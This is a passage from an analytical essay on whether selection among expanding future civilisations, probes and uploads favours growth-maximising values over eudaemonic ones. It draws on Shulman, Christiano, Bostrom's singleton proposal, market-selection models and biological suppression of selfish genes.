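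A slower-growing lineage would lose more time on the ground, where each colony must build up resources before it can launch a seed. If a seed takes a million times a colony's starting resources, a colony growing at 1% a year needs about 1,400 years to accumulate them, and a colony growing at half that rate needs about 2,800. But there would be only two or three such delays on the way to any star. A rival that landed 1,400 years late on the other side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide could still claim much of it. A lineage could then keep many tastes that slow its growth and lose little territory, which would suit the patient civilisation that Shulman describes.

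Leaving early might not help much either. A probe that departs 10,000 years late but flies at 0.999c will overtake one flying at 0.99c after about 1.1 million light-years, less than halfway to the Andromeda galaxy. Until technology stops improving, people who stay home to develop better engines may overtake those who leave early.

All of this depends on machines nobody has built. The 30-gram device must carry an artificial intelligence, lie dormant for up to billions of years, then wake, brake and start mining. The estimate of thirty launches accounts only for collisions with dust between galaxies, and assumes that the probe can fold to a cross-section of one square centimetre. Armstrong and Sandberg note that dust is much denser inside a galaxy, so launching directly from the Sun may not be feasible and the probes might need staging points outside the Milky Way.

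Hanson includes internal failures as well as collisions, and his 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. How long an unattended machine can last is therefore crucial. If probes broke down at a steady rate and lasted ten million years on average, a billion-year flight would need about 10⁴³ probes for one to arrive, while a ten-million-year flight would need only three. Settlers would have to travel in hops again, and crossing billions of light-years would take hundreds or thousands of generations, which is plenty for selection to act.

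Such a probe could, however, cross the Milky Way in one flight, even at a tenth of the speed of light. So if machines can last for millions of years but not billions, selection through repeated hops might be weak within galaxies but strong between them.

### How much there is to win

The race has a limit because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Distant galaxies are receding so quickly that a signal sent now would never reach them. Ord calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

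A craft that maintains a fraction f of the speed of light can reach f times as far as light can, and so f³ of the volume. At 0.5c that is an eighth of the affectable universe, and at 0.1c it is a thousandth. Maintaining the speed requires occasional boosts, because expansion slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg find only 4.1 billion galaxies within reach at 0.99c, in part because their probes coast and they count only bright galaxies.

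Even without rivals, a civilisation would therefore want fast ships, but it would have no reason to hurry its departure. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, or about one part in five billion of those within reach. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that waited a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and one that waited ten million years would lose 0.2%. He points out that a year's delay would make up for the loss if it raised the speed of the ships, the odds of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

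These figures are based on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies within reach. Ord thinks settlers would then eventually run into others on every side, so each civilisation would still get a finite share.

The case for waiting also depends on everybody waiting. Two lineages might start from the same star with equally fast ships. If both spend ten million years deciding what to do with the universe, together they lose 0.2% of it. If only one waits, the other stays ten million years ahead in every direction and reaches everything first.

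## Whether patient lineages can compete without losing their values

A lineage that foresees a race can launch now and decide later what to do with whatever it claims, so reflection need not delay its arrival. Suppose it sends probes at 0.99c to a galaxy a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of space, a signal sent at light speed on the same day would get there about ten million years before the probes. People at home could argue about ethics for that long after the launch, and their instructions would still arrive in time.

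The most serious objection to the selection argument is that selection acts on what lineages do, so it may not change what they ultimately value. If two lineages have different final values, but both see that they must expand first, they will expand equally fast and selection won't favour either. In the terms of the Price equation, final values would not covary with fitness. Bostrom's second step would then hold for how lineages behave, but not for their final values.

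### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Shulman made this case in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations that start colonising an otherwise uninhabited universe at about the same time, near each other. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even cause suffering. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much about the waste. But an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe of Eudaimonians alone.

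Both civilisations send self-copying probes. Each probe needs an artificial intelligence to run it, observations to navigate by, and a store of technical knowledge, which Shulman guesses might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create happy people after the race might add one part in a billion to that. The probe would also carry engines, fuel and tools, so the data would be a small part of it, and he supposes that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four days' travel at the speed of light, which is a smaller difference than meteorites and the uneven spacing of stars would make.

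That figure understates the loss, because a faster neighbour also spreads sideways. By the earlier formula for a flat frontier, the Locusts would take a strip about 14,000 light-years wide along the border. This is a seventh of the width of the Milky Way, but tiny compared with the billions of light-years the race covers. The instruction would have to slow the probes about fifty million times as much before the strip became 1% as wide as the distance travelled.

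This works only if the race is finite. Shulman accepts that over a trillion trillion light-years the same penalty would let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything. But the reachable universe is far too small for the Locusts' advantage to build up that much.

He also doubts that the racers would use up most of what they won. His examples of waste include dismantling solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of reaching the frontier, and turning clusters of galaxies into telescopes to help the leaders fly a trillionth faster. Locusts who had fallen behind would willingly do such things. The Eudaimonians would do some of them too at first, because resources spent on speed early in the race can gain them more resources than they use. This return falls as space fills up, since each new colony has fewer places left to send probes, and it is zero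 for the last systems settled.

An expanding civilisation settles most of its systems late, because seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius. It could burn everything in the inner half and still have most of its territory left to live in.

### Christiano's general version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, extends the argument beyond space. He denies that evolution favours self-interest as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will gather resources as eagerly as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, or join with others to stop him, and only later use her share to make people happy.

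History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They act on drives and habits, so the animals that multiplied were those whose immediate drives led them to. Human organisations seem to have a similar weakness. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that want growth only as a means to something else struggle to grow without compromising.

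His other reason is that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children are very imperfect copies of their parents. A charitable foundation can expand only by hiring, and the new staff gradually pull its aims towards those of the population they come from. If future planners could look far ahead and choose their successors' values directly, he thinks selection would stop favoring some final values over others.

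Selection would still favour patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and a political faction that cares about the next century will work to shape it while others try to win this year's vote. Christiano concludes that, if selection is efficient, the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then.

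He finds this encouraging because he thinks people's concerns about the distant future are mostly moral ones. He guesses that a compromise among everyone's long-term values might be ten times worse by his own standards than getting exactly what he wants, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also suspects that altruists would produce most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources, because few others would try to create large, happy populations.

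### How markets select for patience

Economists have modeled selection for patience precisely. In their models, traders live forever, own their property securely, and differ in their beliefs and how much they care about the future. A trader's discount factor, β, is the weight she gives to consumption next year relative to the same consumption now. Markets are "complete" if traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event.

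The simplest case is one in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. As the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2008) explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, such a trader spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each year and invests the rest. Traders with the same beliefs choose the same investments and earn the same return, so their wealth diverges only because they spend at different rates:

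w₁(t)/w₂(t) = (β₁/β₂)^t × w₁(0)/w₂(0)

Suppose two traders have logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99. The first then spends 2% of her wealth a year and the second 1%. After 500 years, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's has fallen to about 0.6% of its starting value. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* reports that a market of such traders converges to a state in which only the most patient remain.

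How quickly the less patient trader loses ground depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility, under which an extra unit is worth half as much when consumption doubles. If it is worth a quarter as much instead, her relative consumption falls to about 8% over the same period, and it still shrinks toward zero in the long run.

Traders also bet against each other when their beliefs differ, and wealth moves towards those who gave a higher probability to what actually happened. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a "survival index":

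s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

In this formula, p is the true probability of each event, q is the trader's estimate, and the sum measures how wrong her estimates are. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

So patience can make up for some error. Suppose the trader with a factor of 0.98 bets every year against the trader with a factor of 0.99 on the toss of a fair coin, and she knows the coin is fair. The more patient trader will outlast her even if he thinks the chance of heads is 55%, but not if he thinks it is 60%. They are evenly matched if he thinks it is about 57%.

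Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any allocation in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. If such an economy is bounded, only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

This supports Christiano, since the index does not depend on what the traders ultimately want. The model has a single good, and a trader who turned her share into music would survive as well as one who built monuments with it.

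A Locust, however, would be more patient than any trader in these models, because it would reinvest everything. Suppose a rival earns the same return but spends 0.01% of her wealth each year. Her wealth relative to the Locust's falls to 37% of its starting value after 10,000 years, and to 0.005% after 100,000. So while wealth keeps compounding, a eudaemonic lineage has to put off nearly all its spending, because devoting even a small fraction of its wealth to music every year would eventually reduce its share to almost nothing.

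### Where the market results fail

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a claim that pays out if a particular lineage reaches the Andromeda galaxy first. Blume and Easley find that when such claims are missing, people with accurate beliefs can lose to people with inaccurate ones. In one kind of example, over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset until the realistic traders sensibly decide to spend more now and save less, which eventually ruins them.

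The results can also fail when consumption grows quickly (Blume and Easley 2010, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*). Someone who expects to be rich later, and who values extra consumption much less as she gets richer, has little reason to save. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year. If the trader with a discount factor of 0.99 values an extra unit of consumption a quarter as much each time her consumption doubles, she will lose to the trader with a discount factor of 0.98 who values it half as much.

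In a growing economy, selection favours desires that are hard to satisfy. A desire for as many happy people as possible would do well, as would a desire for as many monuments as possible, but a desire for a modest and comfortable life would not. The effect requires exponential growth, so it wouldn't continue indefinitely in a civilisation whose resources grew only with the cube of time.

The theorems also assume that traders are strongly averse to losing everything. Christiano says that he considers a world with twice as many happy people twice as good. An agent with that view would repeatedly stake all its wealth on a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all, because the expected gain is 20% each time. After twenty rounds its expected wealth would have grown 38-fold, but the chance that it had anything left would be about one in 27,000. The agent could protect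 itself by splitting its wealth among many independent gambles, perhaps one in each galaxy. A lineage that still lives around one star may not be able to do this, in which case selection would favour caution as well as patience.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that, under uncertainty, a firm that maximises its expected discounted dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, while other policies give it some chance of lasting forever. The firm exists to pay dividends, but paying them leaves it less money to cover unexpected losses. A lineage that plans to enjoy any of its wealth before the competition ends faces the same problem.

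### Foresight and self-control

Hanson objected that the plan needed foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This seems right for a machine that follows a fixed plan, but a society of pioneers who spent thousands of generations suppressing every taste that slowed them down would be much less likely to remember why they had started.

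The plan also requires a lineage to change its behaviour at the right time. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson considers settlers who inherit only simple habits, such as launching a certain number of years after landing, and who barely adapt to their surroundings. They couldn't switch from racing to living well, and other settlers might switch too soon. A colony that has fallen behind by bad luck may catch up by good luck, so Hanson expects lineages that give up easily to become rare near the front.

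A reader of Christiano's post raised the related doubt that the first planners with fixed values might be too inefficient to survive competition with other kinds of minds and organisations, even if they could survive as a singleton. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could prevail only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

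That exception may be important. If whoever lands first in a star system can hold it forever, a short-sighted lineage that expanded quickly could take many systems before better planners existed. Christiano conceded that he hadn't addressed how values might change in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle this well, but put the probability below 90%.

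### Value drift during the wait

Another weakness of an instruction that has no effect until the race ends is that nothing during the race helps preserve it. A probe that lost its navigation software would crash and leave no copies of the fault, but one that lost the order to create happy people would fly on as well as before, and all its descendants would be Locusts. Locusts are much less likely to gain such an order by accident, so accidental changes would mostly turn probes with the order into Locusts, even if selection favored neither type.

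If a line of probes has a chance d each year of permanently losing its original purpose, the chance that the purpose survives for T years is exp(−dT). For the purpose to have a 99% chance of lasting ten billion years, d must be no more than about one in a trillion. If d is one in a million, the purpose has a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years but will almost certainly be lost within ten billion.

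Digital error correction could probably meet the stricter standard for stored text. It's less clear that it could preserve the text's meaning as reliably, since a mind that learns during the journey may come to interpret "a rich, happy life" differently even if the wording stays the same. Sending orders later would avoid having to fix the meaning in advance, but anyone who captured the transmitter or forged its messages could then redirect the whole civilisation.

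Human lineages have much less protection against value drift than machines. Assadi observes that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Artificial minds need not age, and their owners might be able to restore them to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects values to drift a good deal even without selection. He thinks there is little evolutionary pressure on human values today, apart from cases like the contrast between Catholicism, which forbids contraception, and the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation. Values have changed a lot anyway. Even if altruists still have a place in politics in 2500, he expects their specific aims to be very different from those of altruists today.

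### Patient rivals who aren't altruists

Tomasik finds it plausible that selection won't eliminate pure altruism, because altruists who plan for the far future can seek power as effectively as anyone else. But he thinks much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are by-products of our evolution, and that competition may remove those emotions. He expects cooperation between powerful agents to last because it benefits both sides, but is much less confident that compassion will last for those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals.

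He also questions how much patience helps outside financial markets. Corporations and rich people already have a strong influence over governments, and he can't see how caring about events a million years from now would help anyone displace them. Rich egoists will also invest in artificial general intelligence, and the American military already takes an interest in it, so an altruist may not be able to shape it before others realise its importance.

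Egoists can be patient too, since someone who expects to live for billions of years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Tomasik therefore initially assumes that the balance between egoists and altruists in the far future will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people now, with a few who are very altruistic and many who are mildly so. This is only a guess, but he prefers it to a dramatic prediction based on theory alone, because people can often make convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions.

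I think Christiano argues more convincingly that selection need not favour selfishness than that altruism will prevail. A fanatic who wants a monument to his god in every galaxy may be as patient as any philanthropist. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's post, adds that people with our values might not make the future go well even if they had disproportionate influence.

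### When the race doesn't end

The Eudaimonians plan to stop competing and turn to making people happy once there is no more empty space to claim. The Locusts don't plan to stop, and by then they can expand only by taking systems that others hold. The Eudaimonians may therefore face their first serious attack just as they stop competing.

Whether that ruins the plan depends on how much the Eudaimonians must spend on defence. Suppose they and the Locusts have equal resources, the Locusts spend everything on attack, and the Eudaimonians must spend φ times that amount to defend themselves. The Eudaimonians keep 1 − φ of their resources for other uses. If φ is a tenth, they can spend 90% on happy lives. If φ is one or more, they have nothing to spare and must behave like Locusts for as long as the threat lasts.

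A commenter raised this problem with Shulman, who replied that interstellar distances are very large. He accepted that the need for defence might interfere with very long plans, such as extracting a system's energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. But the owners could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone took them. That would get them some of what they wanted, though perhaps much less than if they had been safe.

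### Which values can wait

Competing first and using the resources later suits people who want as much happiness as possible, care little when it happens, and will accept almost any means of bringing it about. They can write down their goal and let machines compete for them, without having to experience the delay. An economy of Bostrom's mindless outsourcers could, in principle, preserve an instruction to create conscious beings later, but no one in it would care if the instruction were lost.

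The strategy is much less useful to people who value things that can't be put off. A parent wants time with their own child, and a musical tradition that nobody plays for a million years has ended, even if the scores survive. A eudaemonic lineage that gave up its music and friendships to win would not be eudaemonic while it competed, whatever it intended to become afterwards.

Selection can still remove values that forbid the competitive behaviour itself, however far-sighted the people who hold them. A civilisation that wants most star systems to remain wild could claim them first and then leave them alone. But one that believes nobody has a right to claim them can't do this, and others with fewer scruples will take them. Pacifists have the same difficulty if holding territory requires weapons, as do people who think it wrong to build minds for a purpose those minds never agreed to.

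A lineage that postpones acting on its values needs the competition to end eventually. The race for space ends when no empty systems remain, but a labour market full of uploads has no such end point. Hanson's ems who work hard and then retire on their savings follow Shulman's strategy on a small scale, but new copies immediately take their jobs. The population as a whole would never reach the stage of spending on its own goals unless something outside the market limited the copying.

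## How a singleton could stop selection

Bostrom thinks a singleton might have to do several things, including limiting the number of copies. He sees only two ways to keep eudaemonic agents from losing to fitter rivals. A society can stop the rivals from arising, or it can change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents have at least one niche in which nobody outgrows them.

He calls the first option a "non-starter" as a main strategy, because learning and enhancement produce new types however accurate copying becomes, and because some people alive today would give up leisure to multiply. Prevention also has to work every time, because a single fitness-maximiser is enough to defeat it if nothing then limits its growth. If there is a 1% chance each year that one appears somewhere, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37%, and through a thousand years about 0.004%. The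 second option is less demanding, because it allows such agents to exist and only has to keep them from taking over.

### Changing who does well

Bostrom rejects the complaint that his remedy would help the weak and unfit, on the grounds that fitness depends partly on institutions. A gifted swindler gets rich where nobody prosecutes fraud and goes to prison where the police are competent. The rules already help determine which types count as strong, and he proposes that people adjust them deliberately.

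The new rules needn't favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, since other types of agent can be useful to eudaemonic ones. Bostrom would act only against types that reduce the total room available to eudaemonic agents, so a singleton could leave most of its economy alone.

### Why a tax beats a ban

The crudest policy would be to forbid uploads from outsourcing their mental functions. But the problem arises because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get things done, so a complete ban would be expensive. Suppose outsourcing cuts the cost of translation by 60%, of bookkeeping by 30%, and of choosing one's friends by 5%. A ban would give up all three savings, while a tax on outsourcing equal to 20% of the original cost would end only the outsourcing of choosing friends and would raise revenue from the other two.

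Bostrom would use such a tax to subsidise eudaemonic minds, at a rate high enough for them to keep thriving. He reserves outright bans for the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies. That division makes sense because a tax lets some of the taxed activity continue, which is fine for bookkeeping but not for something that could do irreversible harm the first time it happened.

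### Why not leave it to the market?

If people value friendship and music, they can spend their own money on them. Governments don't normally tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves now, so it isn't obvious why they should subsidise eudaemonic living. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect this way of living.

One is that very powerful fitness-maximisers might steal what the eudaemonic agents own, in a coup or through many small raids, or lobby for laws that unfairly favoured themselves. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Taken alone, the risk of theft is an argument for better courts and police rather than for a subsidy, though even perfect courts couldn't protect resources that nobody owns yet.

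Preferences also change. Eudaemonic agents, or their children, may occasionally become fitness-maximisers. Unless at least as much wealth passes from fitness-maximisers to eudaemonic agents, the eudaemonic share of wealth will fall even if nobody steals anything and both types grow equally fast.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a million people would each give $50 to be sure that such life still existed in the distant future, and a fund could secure it for $10 million. If everyone paid $10, each would be $40 better off by their own reckoning. But if one person's $10, a millionth of the fund, improves the odds of success by about one in a million, it is worth only 0.005 cents to her, so she spends the $10 on something else. Everyone else does the same, so the fund raises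 no money.

This last reason is strongest when there are many small owners. A lineage that held a tenth of all wealth would get a noticeable part of the benefit from its own spending, and might pay for the fund alone. The reason also applies only to the wish that eudaemonic life should continue somewhere. Someone who simply wants to play the violin gets the whole benefit of playing, so she doesn't need a subsidy to motivate her, though she may need one to keep up with rivals who don't play.

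### What the subsidy would cost

Bostrom gives no figures, so here is an invented example. Eudaemonic agents' wealth grows at 3% a year and their rivals' at 5%. The eudaemonic agents hold a share p of all wealth. Each year the government takes τ percentage points of the rivals' wealth and pays it to the eudaemonic agents. Since the rivals own 1 − p of the total, the payment adds τ(1 − p)/p points to eudaemonic growth. Shares stay constant when both sides grow at the same rate:

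3 + τ(1 − p)/p = 5 − τ

The solution is τ = 2p, and the whole economy then grows at 5 − 2p per cent a year. If each side owns half of the wealth, a tax of one percentage point is enough, and everyone's wealth grows at 4 per cent a year.

Over a century, with continuous compounding, the economy would grow 84-fold without the tax and 55-fold with it, so the tax would make the final total about a third smaller. But without the tax, the eudaemonic agents' wealth would grow only 20-fold, and their share would fall from half to 12%. With the tax, their wealth would grow 55-fold, leaving them nearly three times as wealthy, and on Bostrom's view their wealth is what matters.

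A more patient government could do better still by letting the rivals grow untaxed for the whole century and then transferring enough to make the shares equal again. Eudaemonic agents would finish with over 50% more than under the yearly tax. Before the transfer, however, the rivals would own 88% of everything, and they might refuse to pay. The yearly tax slows growth, but it keeps the rivals from becoming much more powerful than those who collect it.

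Changing preferences raise the tax required. If half a per cent of eudaemonic wealth passes to the rivals each year because its owners have lost interest in play, the tax in the equal case has to rise from 1 point to 1.5. The rate must also rise whenever the rivals discover a way to grow faster, so a legislature could not set it permanently.

### Selection among governments

Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, compare wasteful competition to trees in a forest. A tree that stayed short while its neighbours grew would get almost no light, so every tree grows tall. But the forest as a whole catches no more sunlight than it would if every tree were short, and tall trees need more water and blow over more easily. A forester could solve the problem by keeping all the trees short, but if his land bordered an untended wood, the taller trees there would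 still shade those along the boundary.

A government that taxes its fitness-maximisers faces the same difficulty as the forester. Suppose that a second power, beyond the government's reach, taxes nobody and grows at 5% a year, while the first grows at 4%. The first power's size relative to the second halves about every 69 years (ln 2/0.01), so after 690 years it is about a thousandth of what it was. The tax ends competition among the government's own citizens but makes the government less competitive against its neighbour. Bostrom says that selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level".

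How quickly this happens depends on how much of its wealth the first power devotes to eudaemonic life:

| Eudaemonic share of wealth | Tax on rivals, in points | Growth of the whole | Time for relative size to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 4.8% | 347 years |
| 50% | 1 | 4% | 69 years |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.2% | 39 years |

A society can therefore keep a small reserve of eudaemonic life for a long time without becoming much less competitive, but one that is mostly eudaemonic falls behind within a lifetime or two.

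These periods would be much shorter in an economy of uploads. In the case with equal shares, the first power's relative size halves in the time the second power takes to double five times, which is 69 years at 5% growth a year. If the outside economy doubled every month, as Hanson estimated for an economy of ems, and all the growth rates scaled up together, the halving would take five months.

The policy might fail even without the decline. Bostrom points out that governments which expect to be overtaken may cut back their eudaemonic activities beforehand, so the subsidy could end soon after a rival is detected.

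He allows one exception, for policies that don't slow growth. If Hanson is right that rested and sociable workers produce more, a government could encourage rest and friendship without falling behind its competitors. A singleton is needed to protect only the parts of a good life that do slow growth.

Pollution control is a modest present-day parallel. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* observes that strong fines for pollution are more common within nations than between them. It argues that rules for managing a resource usually appear only after a society has grown to the scale of the resource, and that until then competition between smaller societies favours those that extract more. Its evidence is that carbon emissions per person rise with a nation's level of human development, and that among large corporations, those with more revenue emit more. These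 correlations don't show that emitting more makes a nation or company outgrow its rivals, since rich societies may simply use more energy. The difference in fines is closer to what Bostrom would predict than the correlations are.

### Conditions for success

A singleton of any form would have to meet several conditions before it could keep the fitness function where it wanted it.

1. It must have no outside competitor. An independent colony within reach would play the part of the second power in the example. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone most settlement of space until it knew how to keep the settlers loyal. Because galaxies pass out of reach so slowly, even a long delay would be cheap, provided that nobody slipped away in the meantime.
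2. It must be able to enforce its rules inside. An agent who evaded the tax would grow at 5% a year among taxpayers growing at 4%, and that advantage would eventually give even a tiny lineage of evaders most of the wealth. Selection would then have favoured skill at hiding.
3. It must act early. Uploads could multiply faster than most parliaments can pass a law, and settlers who left at nearly the speed of light would be hard to call back.
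4. It must know which traits to protect, and be able to recognise them.
5. Whoever makes its decisions must want to protect them, and go on wanting to.

The fourth condition is hard to meet because a tax office can't observe consciousness directly. It would have to rely on a measurable proxy, such as hours spent making music. An unconscious system that produced the required hours at the lowest cost would collect the subsidy and multiply. In the experiment with arithmetic agents, a market that paid for answers without checking them ended up with agents that were usually wrong. A subsidy for signs of inner life might likewise fill the world with systems that show those signs but aren't conscious. The office could revise its test each time someone exploited it, but only if it noticed.

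A singleton might also protect the wrong things. A related worry is that it would have to forbid novelty. Bostrom replies that it could permit experiments and intervene later if one turned out badly. This gives it time to learn but does not help with harm that nobody notices. One such harm might be a slow loss of consciousness among beings who still talk about their feelings.

Heylighen and Campbell's essay bears on the fifth condition. It describes laboratory groups of five people who each held a few playing cards and sent messages to assemble the best possible poker hand. Groups in which every message passed through one central person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. Heylighen and Campbell infer that a coordinator is so useful that a group can be better off with one even if its leaders take a great deal for themselves. But the coordinator also has the best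 opportunity to use the organisation for personal advantage. Their example is the senior officials of the Soviet Union, who had special shops and easier university admission for their children.

A singleton could still work if its rulers were fairly greedy. If they took 10% of all wealth for themselves but ran the tax properly, eudaemonic agents would be better off than in a world without a singleton, where their share fell towards zero. Competition for the office that sets the tax is more worrying. Candidates who care more about winning than about eudaemonic pursuits such as music may be better at getting the job, and fitness-maximisers would have strong reason to support them. Selection would then act on the decision-makers, the only part of the arrangement that the tax doesn't reach.

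Small societies seem to have had an answer to this. Heylighen and Campbell note that the simpler societies anthropologists study often have ways to monitor their leaders and limit their power. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, propose that early humans evolved towards egalitarian societies that suppressed competition among their members, and that this helped culture accumulate quickly. But everyone in a small band can watch everyone else, whereas a civilisation of billions has to delegate the monitoring to people who then become leaders themselves.

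The second, fourth and fifth conditions all push towards more surveillance or more centralised power. In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones that pursue only growth and power, and he arrived at a similar trade-off between goodness, competition and control.

### How bodies and colonies suppress competition

Living things already contain many small examples of a higher authority suppressing competition beneath it. A human body is made of trillions of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone and competed with one another. Biologists call the joining of such independent individuals into larger ones a "major evolutionary transition". The standard examples given in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) are the complex cell, which arose when one simple cell engulfed another; the multicellular body; and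 the insect colony with a queen and workers.

The first kind of control works on genes. An animal carries two versions of most genes, and meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each version an equal chance of being passed on. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes "meiotic drivers", pieces of DNA that raise their own chance, in some cases by killing the sperm that carry the other version. A driver can spread even when it harms the animal, much as a fitness-maximiser can spread while making its society worse.

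Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, studied a driver in fruit flies. Half of a male's offspring should inherit any given chromosome, but when nothing interfered, all of them inherited the one with the driver. Yet in each wild population, fewer than 10% of the relevant chromosomes carry it. The researchers crossed the driver into 90 strains descended from North Carolina flies and found that over half had other genes that weakened it. These suppressors appear to benefit the flies that carry them. Among males with the driver, those that also had one strong suppressor produced about twice as many offspring, because fewer of their sperm died. The harm the driver does to its carriers probably also helps keep it rare.

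Scott and West (2019) use a mathematical model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* to explain why such suppression should be common. A driver gains at the expense of the rest of the genome, so a mutation almost anywhere in the genome will tend to spread if it disables the driver. The more harm a driver does, the more likely a suppressor is to spread, and the faster it spreads. This is close to Bostrom's second option. The suppressor takes away the driver's advantage but leaves the driver in the population. But control is never complete, and *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* reports that drivers are more common and widespread than biologists used to think.

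In many ants, bees and wasps, workers police one another's reproduction. They can't mate but can still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and other workers often stop them. *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* lists aggression and the destruction of eggs among the methods. Relatedness explains why. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2 and to a son of the queen 1/4. If the queen has mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is close to 1/8. Selection therefore favours workers that lay their own eggs but raise the queen's sons rather than other workers' sons. If the queen has mated only once, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8, and this reason for policing disappears.

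So the enforcers in both cases gain from enforcement. A singleton's inspectors would need a similar reason to do their work honestly, and they might not have one.

Cancer develops when a body's control over its cells fails. A cell that escapes the usual limits on division leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and selection then favours cells that divide even faster, until they may kill the body. According to *Cancer across the tree of life*, complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, so ways of restraining such cells have evolved repeatedly. The risk increases with body size. Bourke explains that the first multicellular bodies were small clones with hardly any mutations, but larger bodies need more cell divisions, and each division can produce a new mutant.

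### What bodies do that a singleton couldn't

Bodies also rely heavily on limiting variation, the option that Bostrom rejects. Almost every animal starts as one cell, so all its cells begin with nearly the same genes and selection has little variation to act on. Variation builds up during life, but most of it dies with the body, and the next generation starts again from a single cell. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this bottleneck to the origin of the most integrated insect colonies, which evolved from families founded by one female who had mated with one male.

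A society that copied this method would have to wipe itself out every generation and regrow from one approved mind, which few people would want. But a singleton that lasted for millions of years without such restarts would keep accumulating variants and have to rely on policing much more than a body does.

Biologists also disagree about how much policing contributed to the transitions. According to Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma thinks common interests created colonies and policing only helped to shape them later. If a pair founds a colony and never takes other mates, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own offspring, so raising siblings instead passes on her genes just as well. Bourke agrees that there was no conflict at the origin of multicellular bodies, since the cells were clones, but he doubts that this was true of insect colonies. A worker who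 replaced her mother as queen would have offspring of her own, but her sisters would then be raising nieces and nephews, to whom they are less closely related than to siblings. Permanent workers could evolve only once something had removed the benefit of such takeovers.

The dispute matters here because rival civilisations are more like the unrelated partners in the first complex cells than like clones or sisters. Descendants of one partner, the mitochondria, still have their own DNA. Evolution limited the conflict largely through inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent, which keeps competing strains from meeting in the same cell. So unrelated partners can form a lasting union, but in this case one of them lost control over its own reproduction. If Boomsma is right, there is little precedent for enforcement creating a union among parties with conflicting interests.

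An even larger difference is that bodies and colonies are products of selection, descended from those whose controls worked. Bourke warns that living species don't include any lineages that internal conflict drove to extinction, so looking only at the survivors makes control seem easier than it was. Bostrom finds the same kind of filter in the history of life as a whole.

*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* argues that competition could produce societies able to manage a planet if many societies each controlled one, but that humanity has "only one patch". A singleton would likewise have no history of selection among competitors. The lack of competitors would protect its generous policies, but it would also mean that no rival could replace the singleton if its policies failed.

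Outside rivals also help to hold groups together. Heylighen and Campbell say that human loyalty evolved largely for conflict between groups and therefore works against organising the whole world. *Evolution of the polycrisis* also predicts that cooperation will be less stable at the global level, where there is no outside group. A singleton could not rely on fear of outsiders to keep its citizens cooperating.

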